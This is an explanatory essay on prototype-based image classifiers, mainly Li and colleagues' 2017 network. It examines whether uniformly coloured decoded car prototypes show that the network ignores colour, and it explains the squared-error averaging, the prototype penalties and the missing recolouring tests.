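# What decoded prototypes show about the features an image classifier ignores

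## Prototypes, codes and invariance

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Some neural networks learn a small number of reference points, called prototypes, during training and classify a new picture by how near it lies to each of them. Some of these networks also have a decoder, which can turn each prototype into a picture so that people can see what the network compares its inputs with. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained such a network to tell the viewing angle of a car, and the decoded prototype cars were all the same colour. Whether the classifier therefore ignores colour depends on what "ignore" means, because the word can stand for several facts, each of which calls for different evidence.

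### One car through the network

One example input is a computer-rendered image of a red car, 64 pixels high and 64 wide. Each pixel has three colour values, so the image *x* is a list of 12,288 numbers. The network has to assign it to one of eleven viewing angles, from −75° to 75° in steps of 15°.

The encoder, *f*, turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, *z* = *f*(*x*), called its code or latent representation. The filter sizes that Li and colleagues give for their car network imply a code of 1,690 numbers. Their network for handwritten digits compresses 784 pixel values into 40 numbers. The decoder, *g*, turns a code into an image. The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. When the decoder is given the code of a real image, its output, *g*(*f*(*x*)), is called the reconstruction of that image. Training penalises the squared difference between the reconstruction and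 the original, which pushes the encoder to keep whatever the decoder needs to redraw the car.

To classify the car, the network compares its code with the prototypes. Each prototype *p*<sub>j</sub> is a list of 1,690 numbers, like the code, and the network computes the squared distance ‖*z* − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖² from the car's code to every prototype. A matrix of prototype weights, *W*, turns these distances into a score for each class. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. In the simplest arrangement there is one prototype per angle and *W* only flips the sign of each distance, so the angle with the nearest prototype gets the highest score. Suppose the red car lies at squared distance 1 from the 30° prototype and 3 from the 45° prototype. The scores are −1 and −3, and the network rates 30° as e², or about 7.4,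 times as probable as 45°. In the general version the network also learns *W*, and every distance can then affect the score of every class.

A prototype has the same format as a code, so the decoder can turn it into a picture, *g*(*p*<sub>j</sub>), called the decoded prototype. This picture is not guaranteed to look like a car, because the prototype is a free parameter that training adjusts. Li and colleagues therefore added two penalties. R1 pulls each prototype towards some training code, and R2 pulls each training code towards some prototype.

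The word "prototype" has other uses in machine learning. Li and colleagues use it to mean a point very close or identical to an observation in the training set. In few-shot learning, where a system learns a class from a handful of examples, the prototype is often the mean of those examples' codes, and nobody expects it to resemble a real image when decoded.

### Invariance

A function *F* is invariant to a change *T* when

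*F*(*T*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) for every image *x*.

Here *T*(*x*) is a changed copy of the image, such as the same car in blue. *F* can be the encoder alone or the whole classifier, and not saying which causes much confusion. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) states the same condition for a whole set of changes at once, such as all rotations of hue around the colour circle. The exact condition fails if a change alters the output for even one image, so claims about trained networks are usually claims about approximate invariance over some range of images and changes.

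Recognition needs invariance because the same object can produce very different pixels. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that object recognition must often be invariant to pose and to the direction of the light. In the car task, however, the goal is to identify the pose, so an encoder invariant to pose would be useless. Paint is one of the things the encoder should disregard. Training data rarely show every object in every colour, and Lengyel and colleagues give the example of a model that has trained mostly on red cars and struggles with the identical car in blue. A network invariant to hue would apply what it had learned from the red cars to the blue one.

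Ignoring colour lowers accuracy when colour helps define the class. Lengyel and colleagues also built a task with thirty classes, each a digit in one of three colours. An ordinary network reached 71.6% accuracy, but the same network with greyscale input reached only 24.2% because it could not tell a red 3 from a blue one.

### Four claims about colour

| Claim | What it describes | Car example |
|---|---|---|
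| Colour is task-irrelevant | The data | Red cars are no more common at 30° than at any other angle. |
| Colour is absent from the code | The encoder | The red car and its blue copy have identical codes. |
| Decisions are insensitive to colour | The whole path from image to probabilities | Repainting the car leaves all eleven probabilities unchanged. |
| The prototypes do not display colour | The decoded pictures | All eleven decoded cars have the same paint. |

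Whether a feature is irrelevant to a task depends on the statistics of the data, so one can establish it without examining the network. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a feature *n* a nuisance for the label *y* when the mutual information I(*y*;*n*) is zero, meaning that knowing the feature does not reduce uncertainty about the label. Body paint in the car data comes close to meeting this definition by construction. Every car model appears once at each of the eleven angles, so each paint is equally common in every class as long as a model keeps its paint from view to view. A feature can be a nuisance for one task and not for another. Achille's lecture notes, *Group nuisances, invariance and equivariance*, give the example of clothes, which are a nuisance for deciding whether two pictures show the same person, whereas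 the person's identity is a nuisance for classifying the style of the clothes. The source of a colour also matters, since body paint would not help distinguish the front of a car from the back, but the red of a tail lamp would.

Absence from the code is a much stronger condition. It requires *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every repainting *T*, so that no method could work out from the code which version of the car went in. Every step after the encoder uses only the code. If *h* stands for the steps from code to probabilities, then *h*(*f*(*T*(*x*))) = *h*(*f*(*x*)), so absence from the code implies decision insensitivity. Feather and colleagues state the general rule that if two inputs share a representation at one stage of a network that passes information in only one direction, no later stage can recover the difference.

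The implication needs the image-by-image condition. Achille and Soatto also use a statistical version, I(*z*;*n*) = 0, which says that the code carries no information about the feature over the whole dataset. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of red saloons, blue saloons, red estates and blue estates, and the code might be a single digit that is 1 for red saloons and blue estates and 0 for the rest. Knowing the digit wouldn't help anyone guess a car's colour. But repainting any car in the other colour would change its digit, and may change the classifier's decision too.

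Decision insensitivity concerns whether changing the colour changes the classifier's output. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) say that a classifier uses a feature if intervening to change the feature's value changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. A common test is to rotate the hue of the test images and record accuracy at each step. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, ran this test on a standard network for photographs and found that accuracy fell sharply at certain rotations. Such a fall is good evidence of sensitivity, but steady accuracy would be weaker evidence of insensitivity, because a car whose probability for the correct angle drops from 99% to 70% after repainting still counts as correctly classified.

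### Which claims imply which

Decisions can be insensitive to colour even when the code contains it, so the converse of the one firm implication fails. Su and Zhang prove this with a code of two independent parts, (*M*, *Z*), and a classifier that uses only the sign of *Z*. The code gives *M* exactly, but changing *M* never alters the output. For cars, *M* could be the paint colour and *Z* the angle.

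*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes a classifier built from invertible layers, so the input image can be recovered from the representation at any layer before the final projection onto the classes. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, one version had an error of 24.7%, the same as a standard network, but used about seven times as many parameters. A version of roughly ordinary size had an error of 26.7%. Good classification evidently does not require the layers before the final projection to discard anything. Whether ordinary networks discard colour is a separate, empirical question.

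Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a gap between the information a trained network contains and the information it uses. They studied a vision transformer, a network that keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image, whose task was to count objects. In the last layers, a simple linear classifier could read the count from the patches that contained objects with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' numbers with ones from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. The network kept another copy of the count elsewhere, so the experiment is more about unused places than unused features. It still shows that the presence of information is weak evidence that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the distinction between presence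 and use one of their principles for studying networks, and recommend removing or changing the information and observing the effect downstream.

Task-irrelevance implies absence from the code only for an ideal encoder. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) contains a proof that if a change *T* never alters the probabilities of the labels given the image, the optimal encoder treats *x* and *T*(*x*) alike. "Optimal" carries a lot of weight here. Achille and Soatto give a bound that makes the condition visible. For a code that retains everything relevant to the task,

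I(*z*;*n*) ≤ I(*z*;*x*) − I(*x*;*y*).

The left side is the information the code holds about the nuisance, and the right side is the information it holds about the image beyond what the task requires. Identifying one of eleven equally common angles takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. A code with only those 3.5 bits could hold no information about paint. An autoencoder's code needs far more bits because the whole car must be redrawn from it, so the bound allows plenty of information about paint but doesn't establish whether the code holds any.

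A classifier's decisions can also be sensitive to a feature that is irrelevant to the task. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, tested an ordinary network on computer-drawn 3D shapes. It made no errors on hues like those in its training data, but misclassified 51.25% of the images after a global hue shift. Networks with a built-in treatment of hue stayed below 1% error on the same shifted images, so those images still contained the information needed to classify them. A network can also be insensitive to a feature on which the label depends, as the greyscale network was in the coloured-digit task.

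The classifier does not use the decoder to make its predictions. Replacing the decoder after training with one that painted every car green would change the colour of the decoded prototypes but none of the predicted probabilities. Logically, then, uniform colour in the prototypes neither implies nor follows from decisions that are insensitive to colour. Even if the code held no information about colour, the decoded cars could still differ in colour, because the decoder could assign a different colour to each angle. Li and colleagues trained their decoder to reproduce real cars, and they read the uniform colour as a sign that colour was unimportant to the network for determining the angle. Their inference needs further premises about how the decoder, the prototypes and the weights behave.

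### Prototypes drawn by a decoder and prototypes shown as patches

Many later networks have no decoder. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues dropped the decoder because it failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of images instead of whole ones. It turns a bird photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of codes, one for each region. For each prototype, it measures how similar each of the 49 codes is and keeps the best match. Training also replaces each prototype with the nearest region code from the training images of its own class, so the network can display the prototype as the corresponding patch of a real photograph. Prototypes of image parts remain the usual kind in image classification, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes essentially the same arrangement. *ProtoX-AD* (2026), a method for finding anomalies in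 time series, still uses decoding to make prototypes visible.

Patches and decoded prototypes can mislead about colour in opposite ways. A patch shows the bird's colour in the photograph, whether or not the network responds to it. A decoded prototype shows the colour that the decoder produces from a point in the code space. This may be a colour that no car in the data had, and the prototype may omit a colour difference that affects the decision.

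## The network that learned cars of one colour and clothes without detail

Li and colleagues released their paper in October 2017 and published it in April 2018. They wanted a network whose explanations are part of the calculation that produces its predictions. Researchers at the time often trained a network first and looked for explanations afterwards. One such method, activation maximisation, searches for the image that produces the strongest response in some part of a network. These images tend to be grey and hard to interpret, so researchers add a preference for natural-looking ones. Li and colleagues objected that the result then mixes what the network computes with what the preference contributes. Their own network has a decoder that turns the points used in classification into pictures. Their objection still partly applies to these pictures, because training the decoder on real images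 also affects how they look.

### From image to probabilities

They tried the design on handwritten digits, cars and clothes, using the same model for the digits and the clothes. Its encoder passes a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over their input and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each layer roughly halves the width and height. The last layer has ten filters and produces ten numbers at each position in a 2 × 2 grid, for a code of 40 numbers. A sigmoid function maps each number to the range 0 to 1, so the fifteen prototypes can start at random points in the same range.

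The car encoder has only two convolutional layers, and its code is a grid of 13 × 13 positions with ten numbers at each. The filter sizes imply that each number depends on an image window 13 pixels wide. The network therefore compares a car with a prototype position by position, and a difference in paint could add to the distance wherever bodywork appears. The car code is also larger relative to its input, with one number for about every seven colour values, whereas the clothing code has one for about every twenty pixels.

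With *m* prototypes, the score for class *k* is a weighted sum of the *m* squared distances:

score<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>kj</sub> ‖*z* − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖².

A negative weight means that distance from prototype *j* counts against class *k*, and a positive weight means that distance counts in its favour.

Li and colleagues give the distances for one test image of a 6. It lies at 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41 from the three prototypes that look like a 6 when decoded, and at 0.70 or more from the other twelve. The weights from those three prototypes to class 6 are all close to −11, so the short distances lower the score for 6 by only about 9 points. The other twelve prototypes all have positive weights for class 6 and add about 34 points, which brings the score to roughly 24. Class 0 has the next highest score, about 10. Its own prototype is 0.70 away and has a weight of −25.66, which lowers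 its score by 18 points. The network gave the correct answer a probability of 99.99%. Most of the positive score for 6 came from the image's distance from prototypes of other digits, which is easy to miss if the result is explained only by resemblance to the nearest prototype.

### The four terms of the loss

Training adjusts the encoder, decoder, prototypes and weights together to minimise a single quantity:

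*L* = *E* + λ*R* + λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂.

The λs set how much each penalty counts. For the digits, Li and colleagues set all three to 0.05.

*E* is the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct class). An image contributes 0.01 if the network gives its correct class 99%, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. *E* is the only term that uses the labels.

*R*, the only term that trains the decoder, is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels and averaged over the images. The decoder therefore learns from the codes of real images and gets no feedback on its decoded prototypes.

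The other two terms are averages of minimum distances:

*R*₁ = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>j</sub> min<sub>i</sub> ‖*p*<sub>j</sub> − *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)‖²

*R*₂ = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> ‖*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖²

Here *n* is the number of training images. R1 measures how far each prototype is from the nearest training code, and R2 measures how far each training code is from the nearest prototype. Suppose three training images have the one-dimensional codes 0, 2 and 10, and there are two prototypes. Placing the prototypes at 0 and 2 makes R1 zero because both match real codes, but R2 is 21.3 because the image at 10 has no prototype near it. Placing them at 1 and 10 raises R1 to 0.5 and cuts R2 to 0.67. If the two penalties count equally, the second arrangement has a much lower total, even though the prototype at 1 is halfway between two real codes, where there is no training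 image.

R1 helps prototypes decode to realistic pictures because a continuous decoder turns neighbouring codes into similar images, so a prototype close to the code of a real car should decode to something like that car. Searching the whole training set for the nearest code at every step would be slow, so Li and colleagues search only the current batch, which for the digits is a random sample of 250 images. The nearest code changes from batch to batch, so the prototype moves towards different images over time.

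Recording each car's colour in the code lowers the reconstruction error. It brings no lasting reduction in the cross-entropy, since colour does not help to identify the angle. It also tends to raise R2, because eleven prototypes have to lie close to the codes of 1,859 training images, and this is easier when a red car and a blue car at the same angle have similar codes. The loss formula alone does not determine whether the network will record colour.

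### Eleven cars

The car data consist of colour renderings of 183 car models, each at eleven angles. Li and colleagues trained on 169 of the models and tested on the other 14, which gives 154 test images. They used eleven prototypes, as many as there are classes, and let the network learn *W*.

To measure how much the design reduced accuracy, they also trained a network without the decoder and with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes. The prototype network classified 93.5% of the test images correctly and the ordinary one 94.2%, a difference of one image (144 against 145). On the digits, the prototype network scored 99.22% and a regular convolutional network 99.23%.

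The decoded prototypes looked like cars at various angles. They were all the same colour, which the authors describe as "average", although the cars in the training data varied in colour. The authors concluded that the network had learned that "the color of a car is not important in determining the angle".

The learned weights, which Li and colleagues print in their supplement, show that the prototypes do not correspond one to one with the angles. A prototype's most negative weight indicates the class it mainly represents. Two of the eleven prototypes have their most negative weight on 0°, and none has it on −60°. The prototype that mainly represents −75° is also the main prototype for −60°, with weights of −2.09 and −1.89 respectively.

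Li and colleagues then retrained the car network without one or both of the interpretability penalties. The decoded prototypes did not look like real images when both R1 and R2 were removed, or when only R1 was, so R2 is no substitute for R1. When only R2 was removed, some of the prototypes were similar to one another, and the set no longer represented the whole range of inputs. This fits the small example above, where two prototypes satisfied R1 perfectly even though neither was close to the third image.

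These comparisons are good evidence that R1 affects how realistic the pictures are. They are less informative about colour, which Li and colleagues do not discuss for the retrained networks. If the cars had varied in colour after R2 was removed, that would have suggested that the uniform colour came partly from the penalty and not only from the task.

### Fifteen items of clothing

Fashion-MNIST is a set of greyscale product photographs from the retailer Zalando, with 60,000 training images, 10,000 test images and ten classes, including pullovers, coats, sandals and bags. Li and colleagues ran their digit model on it unchanged, again with fifteen prototypes. It classified 89.95% of the test images correctly, while standard convolutional networks of similar size scored between 87.6% and 92.5%.

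When each prototype is matched to the class for which its weight is most negative, pullover, dress, trousers, sandal and shirt have two prototypes each, and the other five classes have one each. The decoded prototypes have fewer stripes, collars and textures than the original photographs. The authors took this as a second sign that the model had recognised what matters for the task, writing that "the contour shape of the input is more useful than its fine-grained details".

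This conclusion is more modest than the one about cars because it ranks two kinds of information without dismissing either, but the data support it less directly. A car's colour doesn't help to identify its angle, whereas a collar could well help to tell a shirt from a pullover or a T-shirt. The network misclassified about 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, and it may have made some of those errors because it ignored details that the prototypes lack. A prototype without a collar therefore doesn't show whether the network is right to ignore collars or would do better if it used them.

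### The case for the authors' reading

The design of the car data supports the authors' conclusion. The paints are spread almost evenly over the angles, so any dependence on colour that the network picked up would be an accident of training that the labels did not reinforce. A network that had found a good solution would not need to use colour.

The network also uses the prototypes to make its decision. In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe the network's explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes", and this is literally true of the distances and weights. The network measures the distance to each prototype using the same list of numbers that the decoder turns into a picture. The uniform colour may therefore play a role in the calculation. If all eleven prototypes have the same values in whatever part of that list records paint, and repainting a car alters only that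 part, then repainting changes all eleven squared distances by the same amount. This change can cancel out between the classes, depending on *W*.

The two prototypes for 0° add a little support. They mainly represent the same angle, so the network could have used one for light cars and the other for dark ones. Both came out in the common colour, so they presumably differ in something else, such as body shape. Similarly, the three prototypes for the digit 6 differ in the shape and position of the loop. One pair of cars is weak evidence, but it is the only place in the car results where colour could obviously have separated two prototypes of the same class.

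The pictures would mean little if the decoder reconstructed images poorly. Li and colleagues measured this on the digits, where the average squared reconstruction error was 4.22 for a whole image of 784 pixels, or a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They took this as assurance that the decoder could faithfully turn prototypes into images. R1 is meant to extend that assurance from the codes of real images to nearby prototypes.

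An outside comparison suggests that R1 worked reasonably well for the small greyscale images. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) compares Li and colleagues' prototypes with pictures from another method, which trains a decoder on the internal activations of an already trained classifier. Neither set shows texture or stripes, and the paper interprets both as focusing on information relevant to classification. It also describes the prototypes as closer to a seemingly random sample than to a typical or average one, with features that few other images in the class share. This would be expected if the prototypes were close to individual training examples.

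The same paper gives more direct evidence for the claim about clothes. Pictures decoded from the second-to-last layer of one standard classifier had more than six times the reconstruction error of pictures from an autoencoder trained only to copy its input. Yet a new classifier trained on the poorer pictures reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for one trained on the autoencoder's pictures. Much of what the poorer pictures got wrong evidently mattered little for telling the clothes apart. The standard classifier had no prototypes, so the result is more about the clothes than about Li and colleagues' network.

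### Measurements missing from the car experiment

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports the final value of R1 for the cars or shows reconstructions of real cars. Both would help to explain why the decoded prototypes are all one colour. If R1 had fallen to zero, each prototype would coincide with the code of a real car. If the car for 30° were red, and the decoder reproduced red cars in red, the decoded prototype would be red too. The prototypes for other angles would take their colours from other cars, so the set should have been as varied in colour as the data, unless those cars happened to be similar in colour.

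Eleven cars in one average colour therefore suggest that a link in this chain failed. The decoder may have given every car much the same colour, perhaps because it tends to average over details it cannot determine. Reconstructions of a few red, blue and white cars would have revealed this. Or the decoder may have handled colour well, but the prototypes lay some distance from any real code, in a region between cars of different colours. R1 allows this because it is a penalty and does not force a prototype onto a real code. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), a review of the field, also lists as a limitation of the method that decoded prototypes need not be realistic or plausible. Li and colleagues suggest in the supplement that stronger penalties could make the prototypes more realistic.

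Interpreting the final R1 would require comparing it with another distance, most naturally the squared distance between the codes of the same car in two colours. If repainting a car typically moved its code by a squared distance of 5, an R1 of 0.1 would place each prototype close to a car of a definite colour. If repainting moved the code by only 0.1, the same R1 would not tie the prototype to any particular colour. The digit results cannot supply this comparison, because the digits are grey and the car network has a different encoder and decoder.

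Later work on the same kind of network gives another reason not to rely on the pictures alone. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) trained a network to separate handwritten zeros from all other digits. They took four prototypes from the last layer of a deeper network, held them fixed, and trained a new autoencoder and new weights around them, reaching 99.83% accuracy. One prototype decoded to a clear 0, and the twelve test images with the nearest codes were all zeros. But when they converted that prototype's weights into shares for the two classes, 66% went to "other digits".

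The 66% corresponds to a small difference between the prototype's two weights, about 0.66, whereas the weights that Li and colleagues found for digits often differ by more than ten. The network also classified all twelve zeros correctly, so the other prototypes must have outweighed this one. Still, the prototype's picture does not match its weights, and the original digit network has a milder case of the same problem. One of its prototypes looks like a 2, but has a weight of only −2.69 for class 2 and stronger negative weights for classes 7 and 8.

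In another experiment, on all ten digits, García-Cuesta and colleagues froze the prototypes at random values and trained the rest of the network around them. Accuracy was about the same as with transferred prototypes, and the decoded pictures were still sharp. Training had evidently adjusted the encoder and decoder so that even arbitrary points decoded to recognisable digits. A sharp picture is therefore weak evidence that the prototype's own values hold something the network learned about the class. The picture depends on the encoder and decoder trained around the prototype, and in the car network these had to reproduce paint as well as help classify angles.

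A recolouring test would have addressed the claim about cars without relying on the decoder. It would involve changing the paint in the 154 test images, keeping the shape, lighting and angle fixed, and comparing the eleven probabilities before and after. Li and colleagues report no such test. The 93.5% accuracy is a poor substitute because the test images come from only 14 car models. If each model has the same paint in every image, the test set covers at most 14 paints and shows no car in more than one. A network that failed on some unusual colour could still have reached the same accuracy.

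The conclusion about clothes has the same gap. Li and colleagues did not test whether removing the stripes from a shirt or adding a collar to a pullover would change the prediction. They released their code, so others can retrain the networks and run these tests.

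## Why decoded prototypes look like averages

The uniform paint of the decoded cars may have little to do with angles. Li and colleagues trained their decoder to minimise squared error. When the code doesn't record a car's colour, the decoder minimises that error by painting the car the average of the possible colours. An average colour can also appear when the code records colour accurately, if the prototype lies between the codes of differently coloured cars.

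### The picture that minimises squared error

The decoder receives only the code. If several training images share a code, the decoder must produce one picture *a* for all of them, and its loss is the average of ‖*x* − *a*‖² over those images. Let *m* be their pixel-by-pixel mean. Writing *x* − *a* as (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *a*) and expanding the square gives

E‖*x* − *a*‖² = E‖*x* − *m*‖² + 2(*m* − *a*)·E(*x* − *m*) + ‖*m* − *a*‖².

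The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The first term is the spread of the images around their mean, which doesn't depend on *a*. The last term is zero only when *a* = *m*, so the best picture is the mean.

*Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) gives this proof for any pair of random variables, calling the first term "irreducible error" and the last "reducible error". In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) applied the result to images. They trained decoders to turn image features back into images and called the ideal output the "expected pre-image", a weighted average of all the natural images that could have produced the features.

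Suppose a red car and a blue car of the same shape receive the same code, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. A pixel of red paint has the values (1, 0, 0) and a pixel of blue paint (0, 0, 1). A decoder that always painted the car red would have a squared error of 0 on the red cars and 2 on the blue ones, an average of 1 per pixel. Painting it the mean colour, a dull purple with the values (0.5, 0, 0.5), would give an error of 0.5 on both. If three quarters of the cars were red, the best colour would shift to (0.75, 0, 0.25). The tyres and windows are the same in both cars, so the decoder can still draw them sharply, but it paints the body a colour that no car in the data had.

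Blau and Michaeli (*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, 2017) point out that an average of valid images need not be a valid image. They added noise to pictures of handwritten digits and computed the restoration with the lowest expected squared error, which was blurry. Zhang, Isola and Efros (*Colorful Image Colorization*, 2016) studied how to add colour to greyscale photographs, where an apple might be red, green or yellow. The average of many possible colours tends towards grey, and they blame the greyish results of earlier systems on losses that favour such averages, as squared error does.

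Stripes disappear in the same way when the code does not determine where they are. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) gives the example of a black-and-white zebra pattern. A flat grey image is half as far from the original as the same pattern shifted by one stripe, so its squared error is a quarter as large. Leaving the stripes out is therefore safer than drawing them in the wrong place.

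*Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015), a paper on predicting the next frames of a video, is an early source on squared error and blur. If a pixel is equally likely to have either of two values, their midpoint minimises squared error even if the pixel almost never has that value. The median minimises absolute error. If 60% of the cars sharing a code were red and 40% blue, a decoder trained on absolute error would show them all as pure red. The picture would look much less like an average than one from a decoder trained on squared error, even though the code would contain no more information about colour.

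A decoder of limited size cannot output unrelated images for neighbouring codes, so in practice it averages over training images whose codes are similar, even though two images rarely have exactly the same code because codes are lists of continuous numbers. In the extreme case, the encoder gives every image the same code, and the best decoder always outputs the mean of the whole dataset, as *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes.

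### Two routes to an average colour

A decoded prototype can have an average colour because the encoder discards colour. The decoder then fills in the mean, both for prototypes and for reconstructions of real cars. In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox converted photographs to greyscale, computed hand-designed descriptors of edges and texture, and trained a decoder to recover the colour originals. The decoder left areas grey when it could not infer their colour, as in some pictures of people. If the car prototypes got their colour in this way, the average paint would be a sign that the encoder is invariant to colour.

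A prototype can also look like an average without any invariance in the encoder. The code may distinguish red cars from blue ones, and the decoder may reproduce both correctly, while the prototype lies halfway between their codes. Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded such in-between points for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Mixing two images' features from its last convolutional layer produced an overlay of the images. Mixing features from the next layer, which has no spatial grid, produced a smooth morph from one image to the other. Li and colleagues' car code is a convolutional grid, so a point between a red car and a blue one would plausibly decode to an overlay of the two, again in purple. The purple would then result from the prototype's position between the two codes, not from a loss of colour in the encoder.

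R2 pulls each prototype towards the mean of the codes nearest to it. When the codes are fixed, R2 is identical to the objective of k-means, a standard method for dividing data into groups. *Autoencoder Based Deep Clustering of Point Clouds* (Alfares, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to group the codes of three-dimensional shapes. The usual k-means algorithm assigns each code to its nearest prototype, moves each prototype to the mean of its assigned codes, and repeats. If equal numbers of red and blue cars are assigned to one prototype, R2 is lowest when that prototype is midway between the mean code of the red cars and the mean code of the blue cars.

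R1 works against this, because the midpoint may be far from any real code. Suppose the red cars have code −1, the blue cars have code +1, and both share a single prototype at *p*. R2 is then *p*² + 1 and R1 is (1 − |*p*|)². If the two penalties have equal weight, their sum is 2 at the midpoint, 2 at either real code, and 1.5 at *p* = ½ or −½. The prototype therefore settles three quarters of the way from one colour's code to the other's, and its picture should have a clear tint.

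With real cars the balance probably moves closer to the middle. The 169 training models come in more than two colours, and a car of some intermediate colour may lie near the centre, which would make R1 small there. The network also computes R1 over one batch at a time. The nearest car may be red in one batch and blue in the next, so some of the pulls cancel out. Each model appears at all eleven angles, so the centre of the colours is in about the same place for every angle. Eleven prototypes near the centre would therefore share a colour, as they would if the code contained no information about colour.

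Other prototype networks show the pull towards the centre more directly. *ProtoVAE* (2022) describes a network with several prototypes per class and a training term that keeps them distinct. Without that term, the prototypes for handwritten digits collapsed to the centre of their class. In *AutoProtoNet* (Sandoval-Segura and Lawson, 2022), each prototype is the mean of a few images' codes, and a decoder turns it into a picture. On photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, the decoded means of five images were generally too blurry for a person to judge whether the network had represented the class well. The paper attributes this partly to the low resolution. A prototype can evidently be useful for classification without resembling any one image, since the network still classified 80.2% of the test images correctly in tasks with five classes, against 80.3% for a version without a decoder.

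The two causes can operate together. Alfares and colleagues warn that an encoder trained jointly with its prototypes can reduce the clustering objective by giving all inputs nearly the same code. Training the car network could have both centred the prototypes and shrunk the colour differences around them.

### Room for colour and for stripes

A complete loss of colour is somewhat surprising because the car code has room to store it. The code contains 13 × 13 × 10 = 1,690 numbers, and three are enough to record a single paint colour for the whole car. Even storing the average red, green and blue at every position would take only three of the ten numbers at each one.

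The reconstruction loss also heavily penalises the encoder for discarding colour. Suppose there are equal numbers of the red and blue cars above, and paint covers a quarter of each image, or 1,024 pixels. Reconstructing every car as purple would add 0.5 per pixel, or 512 per image, to the squared error. Multiplied by the weight of 0.05 that Li and colleagues used for the digits, this becomes about 26. By comparison, giving all eleven angles equal probability produces a cross-entropy of only 2.4. Real paints are less saturated than pure red and blue, so the actual penalty would be smaller, but it could easily remain one of the largest parts of the loss.

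Fine detail has less effect on the reconstruction loss. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that reconstruction devotes a network's capacity to whatever explains most of the variation in pixel values, even if it is little use for recognition. On TinyImagenet, a benchmark of small photographs, classification accuracy was 45% when they kept only the image components that explained the most pixel variance (90% in total), and 55% when they kept only those that explained the least (20% in total).

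Body paint explains a lot of pixel variance because it covers a large, fairly even area, while thin stripes and the edges of a collar explain little. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) adds that when a code is too small for perfect reconstruction, the loss determines which features matter most. Squared error gives most weight to broad, smooth patterns because they contain most of the power in natural images.

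The clothing code has only 40 numbers to represent 784 pixels, so it can't preserve every detail. Those numbers have to describe the garment's outline and shading as well as any print, and stripes alone need values for spacing, direction, contrast and position. An error in the outline usually affects more pixels than a missing collar, so the autoencoder might drop collars even if they were the best clue to the class.

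Autoencoders lose fine detail even when they are trained without labels. Alfares and colleagues trained one on 3,920 three-dimensional models of furniture and bathroom fittings, encoding each as 512 numbers. It reproduced tabletops and chair backs but smoothed away table legs and chair spindles. When the researchers divided the codes of all 4,899 models in the dataset, including those held out of training, into eight groups, 78.9% of the objects belonged to the most common category in their group. An encoder can therefore sort objects by category fairly well even when its reconstructions lack thin parts, but its training did not measure whether those parts help to identify the category. The researchers describe the smoothing as typical of their kind of decoder, so the size of the code may not be the only cause.

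The two observations in Li and colleagues' paper may therefore have different causes. A small code and a loss that favours broad patterns could alone explain the missing stripes and collars. They explain the cars' missing colour much less well, because the code for the cars had ample room for colour and the loss strongly favoured recording it. It is at least as plausible that the prototypes lie between colours as that the encoder discarded colour.

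### Telling the causes apart

Reconstructing individual cars would be the simplest check. If a red car comes out red and a blue copy of it comes out blue, the code contains colour, and the average-coloured prototypes must lie between the codes of real cars. If both come out in the average colour, the encoder has probably discarded the colour difference, although the decoder could also be the cause.

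A final R1 close to zero would also suggest that the code had lost colour, because each average-coloured prototype would then nearly coincide with the code of a real car. But R1 is hard to interpret without the distances between the codes of different cars. In *Deep k-Means*, Moradi Fard, Thonet and Gaussier (2018) trained autoencoders with a reconstruction loss and a clustering loss, the same combination as *R* and R2. They point out that training could make the clustering loss arbitrarily small by shrinking all the codes and prototypes while the decoder compensates. Dividing every code and prototype by ten would divide R1 and R2 by a hundred without losing any information. A penalty designed to prevent such shrinking made no difference in their experiments, so the problem may be rare in practice, but the distances between codes are easy to report.

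A more informative version of this check would find the training car nearest to each prototype and show the original car, its reconstruction and the decoded prototype side by side. If the car and its reconstruction are red but the prototype is grey, the prototype is some distance from the car's code. If the reconstruction is grey too, the encoder or decoder must have lost the colour.

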